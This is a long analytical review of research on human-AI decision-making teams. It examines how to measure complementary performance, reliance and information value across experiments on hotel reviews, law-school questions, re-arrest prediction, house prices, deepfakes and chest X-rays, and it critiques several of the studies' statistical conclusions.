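Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments. Online workers judged hotel reviews, answered law-school admission questions or predicted re-arrests, with advice from an AI. The AI was far better than people at judging the reviews, moderately better at predicting re-arrests, and about as good as people on the law-school questions. Two of the AIs were simple linear models and the third was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Because these systems are old, the results are evidence about how to measure human-AI teams, not about what people can do with current models.

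Guo and colleagues based their main results on the upper bound, which is close to the perfect-hindsight score when few cases repeat. They plot the benchmarks without giving exact values, but the accuracies in the original papers allow a rough check of how much hindsight inflated the benchmarks. This check supports some of the conclusions much more strongly than others.

### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the fakes. The AI classified reviews using only the words they contained and was right on 87% of the test reviews. Each participant judged 20 reviews, earning five cents per review plus two cents for each right answer. Every version of the experiment had 80 participants.

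In Lai and Tan's experiment, people without help were right 51% of the time, according to a table of earlier experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 21% in relative terms. Adding a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate brought the relative improvement to 46%, for an accuracy of 75%. Lai and Tan concluded that there is a trade-off, because people scored higher when the AI influenced them more, but they had less control over the decision.

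Even 75% is 12 points below the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues noted that the other experiments in their table had the same problem, but this comparison doesn't show whether people could have contributed anything. Guo and colleagues concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying complementary performance, because even someone who made ideal use of both the person's and the AI's answers would barely have beaten the AI.

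This conclusion is safe, because even the upper bound showed only a small gain. If people did as well on the AI's mistakes as on other reviews, they were right on about half of the 13% that it got wrong. Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's with perfect hindsight would then give about 94% accuracy, seven points above the AI. To gain any of those points in practice, a person who is right half the time would have to recognise the reviews on which they were more reliable than an AI that is right 87% of the time. The estimate with grouped signals also showed only a marginal gain.

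The participants' main problem was following the AI too rarely. If they had followed it just as often but chosen perfectly when to do so, they would still generally have scored below the AI alone. The reliance loss therefore generally exceeded the whole attainable gain.

Guo and colleagues also compared a display that stated the AI's accuracy with a heatmap that shaded the words with the most weight in its prediction. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy statement. They think the statement helped people tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones. This explanation is less convincing, because the same 87% appeared beside every review and so contained no information about which predictions were wrong. It could have helped indirectly, for example if people then overruled the AI only when they were very sure. In a further test by Lai and Tan, though,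 people followed the AI more when they saw any accuracy figure, even one that indicated poor performance, so they don't seem to have used the number with much care.

### Law-school admission questions

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to give teams a better chance of outperforming both members. They took 20 four-option logical reasoning questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI, RoBERTa, answered 13 correctly (65%), and people in a pilot study were right 67% of the time.

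The main experiment had about 100 people in each group. One group worked without the AI. The other groups saw its answer and a confidence figure, and most also saw short explanations that the researchers prepared with the help of the book. The explanations supported the AI's preferred answer, its top two answers, or its preferred answer with the second added only when the AI was unsure.

Every group with the AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone. The group that saw only the AI's answer and confidence figure was 20% more accurate, in relative terms, than people without help. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues took as a sign of over-reliance.

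Guo and colleagues reached a different diagnosis when they reanalysed the data. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, instead of adjusting how much they trust it overall.

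That advice holds even without the benchmark. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, each is right equally often when they disagree. Someone who follows the AI less often, without getting better at choosing when to, will on average lose as many right answers as they gain. A warning that only lowered trust would therefore have helped little here.

The size of the gap is harder to establish. Guo and colleagues describe "considerable room for improvement", but the data contain only 20 questions, and the analyst knows which seven the AI got wrong. An ideal decision-maker who can recognise each question will never follow the AI on those seven. If people were right on 67% of them, the benchmark is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.67 = 88%, the score with perfect hindsight.

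Grouping the signals should correct for this, and in an appendix Guo and colleagues again report considerable room for improvement. However, they describe their cross-validation as a random split of the experiment's data. Everyone answered the same 20 questions, so if they split the data by individual answers, nearly every question ended up in both parts. A rule such as "ignore the AI on question 7" would then pass the test, although it is useless for any new question. The grouped estimate may therefore be nearly as inflated as the upper bound. Holding back whole questions would be a better test, but seven mistakes are too few to learn much from.

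In one respect, hindsight is a fairer standard for these logic questions than for hotel reviews. The answer to a logic question follows from its text, so a perfect reasoner would get every question right without luck. The room for improvement is therefore real in principle, but some of it comes from the difficulty of the questions. A person often has to solve a question to know that the AI's answer is wrong, and a better display could remove only part of the resulting discrimination loss.

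The same paper includes a task that Guo and colleagues did not reanalyse, and it shows how much the judgement of a team depends on the standard used. Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of them, people alone on 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence on 89%. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was more confident and on 18 of the other 25.

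Suppose someone follows the AI on the half of the reviews where it is more confident, answers the rest alone, and gets 82% of those right. They will score (96% + 82%) / 2 = 89%, the same as the actual teams. Someone who knew in hindsight when the AI was wrong, and answered alone only then, would score 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.82 = 97%. An evaluator using the hindsight standard would conclude that the teams fell eight points short, while one who asked only for sensible use of the confidence figure would find nothing to criticise. The best attainable score is somewhere in between. The text of a review contains more clues than the confidence figure does, but people probably also find the reviews that confuse the AI harder than average, which would lower the simple rule's score.

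### Predicting re-arrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, showed 531 people short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Participants estimated each offender's probability of re-arrest within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. They practised on 14 profiles with feedback on the outcomes, then judged 25 more with a statistical tool's risk estimate but no feedback.

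The experiment tested whether people anchor on the tool's estimate if they see it before making their own judgment. About half of the participants saw the estimate together with the profile. The rest made their own judgment first, then saw the estimate and could revise their judgment.

| | Yes-or-no accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 56.7% |
| People who saw the tool's estimate at once | 57.4% |
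| People who judged first, then saw the estimate | 57.6% |
| Tool alone | 66.3% |

Fogliato and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two groups and no sign of anchoring. Since 42% of the offenders were re-arrested, always predicting "no re-arrest" would have been right 58% of the time, slightly more often than people were with the tool's help.

Guo and colleagues argue that the groups performed differently despite their similar scores. Both the baseline and the benchmark differed between the groups, and the tool alone would have scored slightly higher on the profiles that the first group saw. The group that judged first therefore did better relative to what was attainable.

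The correction is right in principle, but the baseline difference was small and probably due to chance, since participants saw different random selections of profiles. This difference is no reason to think that judging first makes the task easier or harder. Showing both groups the same profiles would have avoided the problem.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that people who judged first had a lower reliance loss, though a slightly higher discrimination loss. But in their appendix they write that, with grouped signals, the anchoring condition "can improve the reliance loss" over the other condition, which reads as the opposite result. This may be a slip of wording, since they also state that every conclusion held. As it stands, the reanalysis is weak evidence that judging first improves reliance.

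Hindsight distorts the benchmark more here than in the other two experiments. People's initial predictions, made before they saw the tool's estimate, matched its yes-or-no prediction in 61.7% of cases, so exactly one of the two was right in the other 38.3%. Given the accuracy of each, at least one was right in about 81% of all cases. The upper bound should be close to 81%, more than 14 points above the accuracy of the tool alone.

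Almost none of that gain was attainable. Fogliato and colleagues trained four kinds of algorithm on about 82,000 records, and all four were right about 66% of the time. Algorithms that used only the details shown to participants did nearly as well. Participants guessed from those same details, so their guesses couldn't add any facts about the offender. Unless all four algorithms missed an important pattern, the best attainable accuracy was close to 66%. The teams were about nine percentage points below that, but they could have closed the gap by following the tool every time.

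In the reanalysis, Guo and colleagues also concluded that people were better at estimating probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions, partly because the probability estimates scored much higher on a common scale. That conclusion depends on the scoring. A yes-or-no prediction earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, while a probability earns 1 minus the squared error. Someone who knows nothing about the offenders therefore earns 0.75 by answering "50%" every time, but averages 0.5 by flipping a coin for each yes-or-no prediction.

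Their other, better reason is that the tool's advice improved people's probability estimates but did not clearly improve their yes-or-no predictions. Fogliato and colleagues found the same with a different measure, the chance that a person who was re-arrested had received a higher risk estimate than one who was not. The tool's help raised this chance from 60.1% to 62.9%. People's predictions often contradicted their own estimates. They predicted re-arrest in about a quarter of the cases where they had put its probability below 50%.

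### When participants gave no first answer

Measuring reliance requires each person's own first answer, but many of these participants never gave one. In the experiments with hotel reviews and law-school questions, separate groups worked without the AI. In the re-arrest experiment, half of the participants saw the tool's estimate right away. Guo and colleagues describe the human's answer in all three tasks as a draw from the answers people give to the same case, so other people's answers can replace the missing ones.

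This substitution can make reliance seem higher than it was. Suppose a participant ignores the AI and flips a coin for every hotel review. In the cases where the stand-in disagreed with the AI, the participant's answer will still match the AI's about half the time, so an analyst would calculate a reliance level of about 50% instead of zero.

The re-arrest experiment allows the reliance level to be calculated directly for the half of participants who judged first. They changed their yes-or-no prediction in 10.2% of cases, and their agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. About 7% of all predictions must therefore have switched to match the tool's, and about 3% must have switched away from it. They had initially disagreed with the tool in 38.3% of cases, so their reliance level was only about 18%.

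The 3% that moved away do not fit the framework, which assumes that there is nothing to decide when the person and the AI agree. One possible explanation is that participants saw the tool's risk estimate but not its yes-or-no prediction. Someone who had predicted "no" might have switched to "yes" on seeing a risk of 45%, although the tool also predicted "no". If such changes lower the team's score, the formula counts the drop as discrimination loss. The same happens on the law-school questions when a wrong final answer matches neither the AI's answer nor the stand-in's. Some of the measured discrimination loss may therefore have little to do with judging the AI.

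### An analysis without a benchmark

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with another method, signal detection theory. The datasets included the hotel reviews, the re-arrest predictions, and the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues, but not the law-school questions. The method uses the rate at which people follow the AI when it is right and the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. From these it calculates one number for how well people tell good advice from bad and another for their general tendency to accept or reject advice.

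The method doesn't require an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, so it has no benchmark that hindsight could inflate. For the same reason, it can't show whether anyone could have been better at telling good advice from bad.

On average, people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People followed the AI in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong. Out of 100 cases, this gives:

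| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person followed the AI | 7 | 3 |
| Person kept their own answer | 14 | 10 |

People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since the AI was right more often when they followed it than when they didn't. But the AI was still right in 14 of the 24 cases where they rejected its answer. If they had always followed it, they would have got about 21 of the 34 disagreements right instead of 17 or 18.

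The averages combine very different tasks, and Berger and colleagues found that the problems varied by task. On the hotel reviews, people were poor at telling good advice from bad and followed the AI too rarely. Following it more often would have helped a great deal. On the book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, people's general tendency to accept advice was already close to neutral, and they could have improved most by telling good advice from bad more accurately. Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast between the hotel reviews and the law-school questions, so the contrast is probably not an artefact of the upper bound.

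Berger and colleagues also tested a way around the problem. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The method required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it works only if people are reasonably good at the task. By the paper's formula, it would be right on about 70% of the hotel reviews, far below the AI's 87%.

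### Why stronger AI leaves less to gain

When the AI is the more accurate member of a team, choosing between its answer and a person's can't improve on the AI's accuracy by more than its error rate. That limit is 13 percentage points for an AI that is right 87% of the time and one point for an AI that is right 99% of the time.

The attainable gain is usually much smaller than this limit, because the person has to recognise the cases in which they are likely to do better than the AI. In the example of 100 disagreements, the person gained eight points by overruling the AI in the 40 unusual cases, where the AI had a 40% chance of being right and the person 60%. If a better AI had a 45% chance in those cases, the gain would be four points. At 50%, the gain would be zero, even though the person could still tell which cases were unusual and the AI would still be wrong in 32 of the 100 disagreements.

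Information that the AI lacks can preserve the gain if it concerns cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time overall, and the person knows a further fact that settles the answer in one case out of ten. The person can add only half a percentage point to overall accuracy if the AI is right in 95% of those cases, but four points if it is right in only 60% of them because it lacks that fact.

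Bansal and colleagues note that a team member who is much less accurate than the other may still be valuable if their errors are independent. But independent errors aren't enough when a person has to choose between two answers. Even if people's mistakes on the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, they would still have needed some way to know when their own answers were right.

People did not have much information that the AI lacked in any of the three experiments. The hotel-review AI did not use word order, so people could read meaning that it missed, but this hardly helped them spot fakes. On the law-school questions, people and the AI had the same text. In the re-arrest experiment, the tool used everything the participants saw, plus several more details of the criminal record. A judge who has heard a defendant in court, or a doctor who has examined a patient, may know things that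 the AI does not.

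## Measuring the information a team left unused

Discrimination loss does not show which piece of information people failed to use. In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*, an early version of their paper on information complementarities, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a way to value each piece separately.

### Complementary information value

The method treats a person's decisions as a clue to the outcome. If people used some piece of information, their decisions should vary with it from case to case. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal user who sees only these decisions and knows how often each decision goes with each outcome. They work out the best payoff this user could get from the decisions alone, and then the best payoff from the decisions plus a further signal. The difference is the signal's complementary information value, or ACIV:

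ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

Here D stands for the decisions of a person, an AI or a team, V is the signal, and R is the best payoff attainable from the information in brackets.

In the umbrella example, the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain on half of all days and 40% on the other half. The table compares three people who see this forecast.

| Takes the umbrella | Average payoff | Best payoff from knowing the person's choices | ACIV of the forecast |
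| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | −25 | −25 | 5 |
| On the 40% days | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| On the 10% days | −42.5 | −20 | 0 |

The third person makes the wrong choice every day. The forecast still has no complementary value, because anyone who knew this habit could work out the forecast from the person's choices and reverse them. ACIV measures the information missing from people's decisions. It doesn't count the payoff that people lose by misusing information they have, which is 22.5 points for the third person.

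An analyst can also swap the roles, using the AI's predictions as D and people's judgments as V. ACIV then measures how much people could add to the AI.

To estimate ACIV from data, Guo and colleagues train two calibrated predictors, one that uses only the decision and another that also uses the signal. For each case, they find the best action according to each predictor. ACIV is how much higher the average payoff is for the actions chosen with the signal.

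A single-case version, which Guo and colleagues call instance-level information value (ILIV), averages only over the cases in which the signal had a particular value. For the person who never takes an umbrella, a 10% forecast is worth nothing, because leaving the umbrella at home is right anyway. A 40% forecast is worth 10 points, because taking the umbrella raises the expected payoff from −40 to −30. The average of the two is the overall ACIV of 5.

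### An explanation built on the measure

Guo and colleagues use ILIV to adapt SHAP, a popular method for explaining an AI's predictions. SHAP divides a prediction among the features of the case. For one house that an AI valued at $134,900, SHAP attributed −$13,300 to the lack of a fireplace and −$7,500 to the year of construction, 1900. It calculates these figures by hiding some of the features, averaging over the values they might have had, and recording how the prediction changes when it reveals each one. The change depends on which other features are already visible, so SHAP averages the changes over all combinations.

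A feature can change the prediction a lot without adding anything to what people already know. The new method, ILIV-SHAP, hides and reveals features as SHAP does, but at each step it calculates how much the AI's partial prediction would add to the information in people's own decisions. A feature's score is the average increase in this value when the feature is revealed, and the scores add up to the value of the whole prediction for that case.

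In one example about re-arrest, a defendant's single prior offence had the second-largest influence on the AI's prediction, lowering it by 0.139. But it added only about 0.007 to the prediction's value for the decision. Although the two figures are on different scales, a user who saw only the first might spend time on a feature that hardly matters for the decision.

ILIV-SHAP needs a record of decisions that people made without the AI. Its scores therefore reflect what people generally miss, which may not be what a particular user has missed.

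Explanations like these can help real people but not an ideal user, so *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes three quantities. The first is the most that anyone could gain by using all the information about a case. The second is the part of this gain that people's decisions do not already capture. The third is the effect an explanation has when real people see it. Only an experiment with the explanation can measure the third, but researchers can estimate the first two before running one. If either is small, they have little reason to expect the explanation to help.

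### When the payoff is disputed

Like the rational benchmark, ACIV depends on the payoff, which people may disagree about. Guo and colleagues mention that doctors weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. The statistician David Blackwell proposed a way to compare signals without choosing a payoff. He defined one signal as more informative than another if an ideal user could do at least as well with it in every decision problem. For example, a sharp X-ray image is more informative than a blurred copy of it.

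Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. Suppose a second forecast gives a 20% chance of rain on nine days out of ten and 70% on the tenth. Like the first forecast, it is accurate and implies rain on a quarter of all days. The table shows the best average payoff for different levels of nuisance from carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Getting soaked still lowers the payoff by 100.

| Cost of carrying it on a dry day | Chance of rain above which to take it | No forecast | First forecast (10% or 40%) | Second forecast (20% or 70%) |
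| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 17% | −15 | −11 | −15 |
| 50 | 33% | −25 | −20 | −19.5 |
| 100 | 50% | −25 | −25 | −21 |

Someone with a light umbrella should take it every day whatever the second forecast is, so that forecast is useless to them. The first forecast is useless to someone with a very heavy umbrella, who should never take it.

For yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst can test for a Blackwell ranking without trying every possible payoff. Any payoff is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, which is a weighted mix of simple rules like the ones in the table, each with two actions and one threshold. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold from 0 to 100%, it does at least as well under any payoff. Guo and colleagues apply the same test to ACIV by adding people's decisions to both signals.

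Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) show in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* how much the payoff can matter. They combined an AI's predictions for 500 chest X-rays with the readings of five radiologists, who looked for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When false positives and false negatives counted equally, in all 25 combinations the readings that improved the AI's probabilities more also tended to be worth more for the decision. Under a payoff that called for action only if the chance of disease was above five sixths, the readings never changed the best action in 18 of the 25, although the radiologists' knowledge was the same. Even among the cases where radiologist and AI disagreed most, 97% of the readings had no effect on the best action. Shah and colleagues treated the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the correct answer, so their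 figures may overstate what a radiologist's reading reveals about disease.

Shah and colleagues object that ILIV-SHAP doesn't show whether a feature would change anyone's action. The objection is fair when the payoff is the Brier score, which rewards any improvement in a probability and which Guo and colleagues use for both deepfakes and chest X-rays. But the definition Guo and colleagues give works with any payoff. If the payoffs depend on actions, as in the umbrella example, information that never changes the best action has an ACIV of zero.

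### An experiment with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested the measure and the explanation in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 421 people in the United States to estimate the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses alone, then priced them again with an AI's estimate. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as their squared error grew.

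Participants saw six features of each house. Four were easy to understand, including living area and year of construction. Guo and colleagues disguised the other two, year of remodelling and quality of materials, by calling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand, so the second had less information to add. To make the two equally accurate, the researchers added noise to the first AI's data.

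| | Average error | ACIV, in points of average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More complementary AI | 14.3% | 4.61 |
| Less complementary AI | 14.5% | 2.00 |

Participants saw the AI's estimate with no explanation, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and highlighting based on ILIV-SHAP. The highlighting marked features that contributed a lot of information missing from people's own guesses. The next table shows how much the AI's help reduced participants' average error, in percentage points.

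| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More complementary AI | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Less complementary AI | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The new explanation did better than SHAP alone by 1.06 points (p = 0.002) with the more complementary AI, but worse by 0.91 points with the other AI. In the second case, the highlighting could only mark features that participants already understood, so it may have drawn their attention to information they didn't need.

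The experiment does not support the claim that ACIV identifies the better AI partner, although Guo and colleagues write that the results align with their expectations. Averaged over the three displays, the AI with the higher ACIV reduced error by 6.24 points and the other by 5.96, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.555). This small lead came entirely from the display with ILIV-SHAP. With no explanation or with ordinary SHAP, the AI with the lower ACIV did slightly better, so choosing between the two by ACIV would not have helped with either display.

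A likely reason is that much of people's error did not come from missing information. The AIs reduced error by about six points, more than the ACIV of either. This is possible because ACIV is measured from the best possible use of people's first guesses, and the guesses themselves are often much less accurate. If people consistently guess $30,000 too low, an ideal user would correct the mistake without an AI, so correcting it does not count towards ACIV. Real participants can correct it by moving towards the estimate of any reasonably accurate AI, and these two were equally accurate.

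The advantage of the new explanation is also less certain than its p-value suggests. The reported p-values match a calculation that treats all 5,052 pairs of guesses as independent, although each participant contributed 12. If each person's 12 results were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the 1.06-point difference would be about as large as the difference itself. The true standard error is probably between that value and the one that assumes independence.

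The results are also in doubt because the regression behind them, as printed, assumes that the AI's help narrows the spread of errors by the same proportion in every group, so a group whose guesses were worse overall would be credited with a larger reduction in percentage points. In the group with the 6.94-point reduction, final guesses differed from the AI's estimate by 30% of the sale price on average, compared with 20% to 26% in the other groups. Since the AI's own error averaged 14%, this group's final guesses must have been off by about 16% or more on average, so people would have done better by copying the AI. A few extreme guesses probably account for much of the 30% average. Comparing each group's raw errors before and after the AI's help would show whether the new explanation worked.

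Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that they built complementary information into the task. They knew which two features people could not interpret, whereas in a hospital or a court nobody knows in advance what information the person or the AI is missing.

### The same advice under two labels

Guo and colleagues also looked for a link between ACIV and performance in data from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021). Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or whether someone in a census earned at least $50,000 a year. They stated how confident they were, saw advice, and could then revise their answer.

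Guo and colleagues conclude that ACIV predicted the size of the improvement across the four tasks, but two of the tasks are out of order. The advice had more complementary value for the census questions than for the city questions, yet it reduced error less on the census questions. Vodrahalli and colleagues likewise found that, when people thought the advice came from an AI, accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on the census questions and 6.2 on the city questions. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because there are only four tasks and they differ in many other ways.

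No AI produced the advice in these four tasks, although Guo and colleagues describe the adviser as a classifier. Vodrahalli and colleagues averaged the answers of about 50 people, shifted some of the averages at random, and told participants that the advice came either from an AI or from a person. The ACIV figures therefore measure what a crowd could add to an individual's judgment.

The labels allow a better test of whether valuable information leads to better decisions. The advice was the same under both labels, and people were assigned a label at random, so its complementary value should have been about the same. But on the paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 points when people thought the advice came from an AI and by 7.1 when they thought it came from a person. People also changed their answers more often with the AI label, in 52% of cases compared with 46%. ACIV does not measure how willing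 people are to use a piece of information.

### Deepfake videos

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked 15,016 people in two online studies to tell real videos from fakes. People and a leading detection model were similarly accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw the model's prediction were more accurate than either alone, although wrong predictions often made them less accurate. The exact accuracies below come from a summary in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), another study of deepfakes. The last column comes from the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, who evaluated the stated probabilities with the Brier score. For each set of answers, it shows how much an ideal user could improve on having no information, as a share of the attainable improvement.

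| | Accuracy | Share of the attainable information value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 66% | about 15% |
| AI alone | 65% | about 65% |
| People with the AI | 73% | about 30% |

By accuracy, the teams achieved complementary performance. By information value, their answers contained less than half of what the AI's predictions did.

Both results can be right, because accuracy doesn't measure how confidence varies. Suppose half of all videos are fake. One forecaster is 65% sure of every answer and is right 65% of the time. Another knows the answer for 30% of the videos and guesses on the rest, so is also right 65% of the time. Compared with having no information, the first forecaster's answers raise an ideal user's average score by 0.0225, and the second's raise it by 0.075, more than three times as much. If the AI was more like the second forecaster, people who blended its predictions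 with their own impressions may have become more accurate on average while making its confident answers harder to tell from its guesses.

Some of the AI's lead may also be due to overfitting. The AI gives the same prediction every time a particular video appears, so its predictions identify individual videos more precisely than people's varying answers do.

To find out what people overlooked, Guo and colleagues calculated the ACIV of seven features of the videos, including blurriness, darkness and a flickering face. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, a flickering face added the most of the seven to people's judgments and the least to the AI's predictions, which means the AI already made good use of flickering and people did not. But people's answers reflected the presence of someone with dark skin more than the AI's did.

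Seeing the AI's predictions hardly changed how much people could still have gained from these features, apart from a slight improvement for flickering faces. Guo and colleagues think this confirms that people simply relied on the AI without processing the information in its predictions. But people who copied the AI's answers would have benefited from its good use of flickering faces. The result fits at least as well with people paying too little attention to the AI. Either way, telling people to look for flickering would be a more specific remedy than telling them to trust the AI more or to trust it less.

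An analyst who values features one at a time can miss information that is useful only in combination. For example, if someone wins a bet when two coins match, an observer learns nothing about the result until they have seen both coins. Guo and colleagues therefore average a feature's value over all its combinations with the other features. Their method works only for features that the researchers recorded.

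### Chest X-rays and radiologists' reports

In a third analysis, Guo and colleagues compared five AI models with radiologists' reports from a large teaching hospital in Boston. They trained the models to predict heart problems from chest X-rays and used two blood tests to determine which patients had them. On 12,229 new images, the models were about equally good at ranking patients by risk. Four of them scored a patient with heart problems higher than one without 76% to 78% of the time.

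Each model's predictions contained information that the reports lacked, worth at least 20% of the total available information value. The reports also added information to every model, so an ideal user of both would do better than with either alone. The VisionTransformer model added the most to the reports, by a small margin, at every threshold the researchers tested. By Blackwell's criterion, a hospital could therefore prefer it without first agreeing on a payoff.

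The finding that the models could add to the reports is weaker evidence about radiologists than it may seem. A computer program reduced each written report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so the analysis treats anything else in the text, such as how severe a problem looked, as missing. Under the Brier score, a radiologist who judged every image perfectly would still seem to have left information unused if the program labelled both a 60% chance and a 95% chance "positive". The radiologists were also writing for other doctors and were not trying to predict blood test results.

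The finding in the other direction is more reliable, because reducing the reports to three labels can only understate what they add. The radiologists may have known the patient's history, or they may have seen something in the image that the models failed to detect. ACIV does not distinguish between these explanations. In the first case, the developers would need to give the AI more data about the patient, and in the second, a better model of the image.

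### Information that people cannot safely use

These figures are all calculated for an ideal user who knows exactly how each signal relates to the outcome. Real people are often unsure how good an AI is, especially on a new kind of task. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that this uncertainty can prevent even a perfectly rational person from safely using information that would help them.

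In their model, a person and an AI each make an imperfect estimate of some quantity, such as the effect of a planned experiment. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and can easily check how closely the AI's estimates agree with them. Checking the AI's estimates against the truth is expensive because it requires running the experiments, so the person can only narrow the AI's accuracy to a range. They want a way to use the AI's estimates that never does worse on average than ignoring them, whatever the AI's accuracy is within that range.

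If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, this is possible as long as the person can be sure that the AI's estimates track the truth at least a little. If the two tend to make the same errors, agreement between them may only mean that both are wrong. Byun and Wilder prove that the person can then be sure of a gain only if:

γ < δ × s

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and s is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is due to error. γ must be less than half of δ if that share is a half, and less than a tenth of δ if it is a tenth, so the errors must covary less when the person is more accurate.

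Someone who knew the exact relationships could benefit from any AI whose estimates were not completely redundant. ACIV counts all of this information, so it can be positive even when a cautious person has good reason to ignore the AI. In data on forecasting and social science, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, which is the harder case. Prompting the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not always eliminate it.

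## When human and AI share information: a model and an experiment with radiologists

A second opinion is less useful when it is based on the same evidence as the first. If a radiologist and an AI both base their readings of an X-ray on the same shadow, both may be accurate, but the radiologist learns little from the AI's answer.

Two advisers who use different evidence can be more useful together than their separate records suggest. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If their evidence is unrelated and both flag the same patient, the chance is 83%.

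### Overlapping clues

The paper's measure of the AI's marginal value resembles ACIV, but it starts from everything the person knows instead of what their decisions reveal. A perfect user gains exactly this value from access to the AI. It is never negative, so access can't hurt such a user. Real people also pay a penalty for using the answer imperfectly. Under squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between their final answer and the perfect user's:

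Gain from access to the AI = marginal value − penalty for imperfect use

If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would do better without the AI. The equation assumes that people working alone use their own knowledge perfectly. When they don't, as in the experiment with house prices, the AI can help them by more than its marginal value.

To measure overlap, the paper assumes a large pool of independent, equally good clues. The person and the AI each average some of these clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

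Suppose house prices in an area, in thousands of dollars, vary around a known average with a variance of 200. A person estimates one house's price by averaging eight clues, and the error of this estimate also has a variance of 200. The AI averages only four clues, so its error variance is 400. Three of its four clues are among the person's eight, which makes the overlap 75%. The table shows how much weight to give each number.

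| | Area average | Own estimate | AI's estimate | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the AI | 50% | 50% | | 100 |
| Correct weighting | 48.9% | 42.6% | 8.5% | 97.9 |
| Treating the two estimates as independent | 40% | 40% | 20% | 104 |

Someone who treats the estimates as independent counts three clues twice and gives the AI more than double the weight it deserves. The AI's marginal value is 2.1 points, the penalty is 6.1, and the person ends up four points worse off than without the AI. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. How much it costs depends on the overlap:

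| AI's clues that the person already has | Correct weighting | Treating the estimates as independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 of 4 | 87.3 | 88 |
| 2 of 4 | 93.3 | 96 |
| 3 of 4 | 97.9 | 104 |
| 4 of 4 | 100 | 112 |

In this model, an AI always helps if the overlap is below one half, even when the person neglects the correlation. Above one half, a weak AI does harm. With λ for the overlap, and precision meaning one divided by the variance, it starts to help such a person only when:

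AI's precision > (2λ − 1) × (precision of the person's estimate + precision of the area average)

When the AI is strong, a person who treats its estimate as independent of their own can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose the AI has 12 clues and the person has six of the same ones. The AI's expected squared error is 80 if it works alone. Combining both estimates perfectly would reduce the error to 76.9, but treating them as independent would raise it to 81.6.

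The paper concludes that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. It argues that the overlap stays roughly constant from one generation of AI to the next, because a better AI draws more clues from the same pool. But the pool may be too small for the AI to overtake people. In the first example, an AI that could never have more than four clues would never do better than the person with eight.

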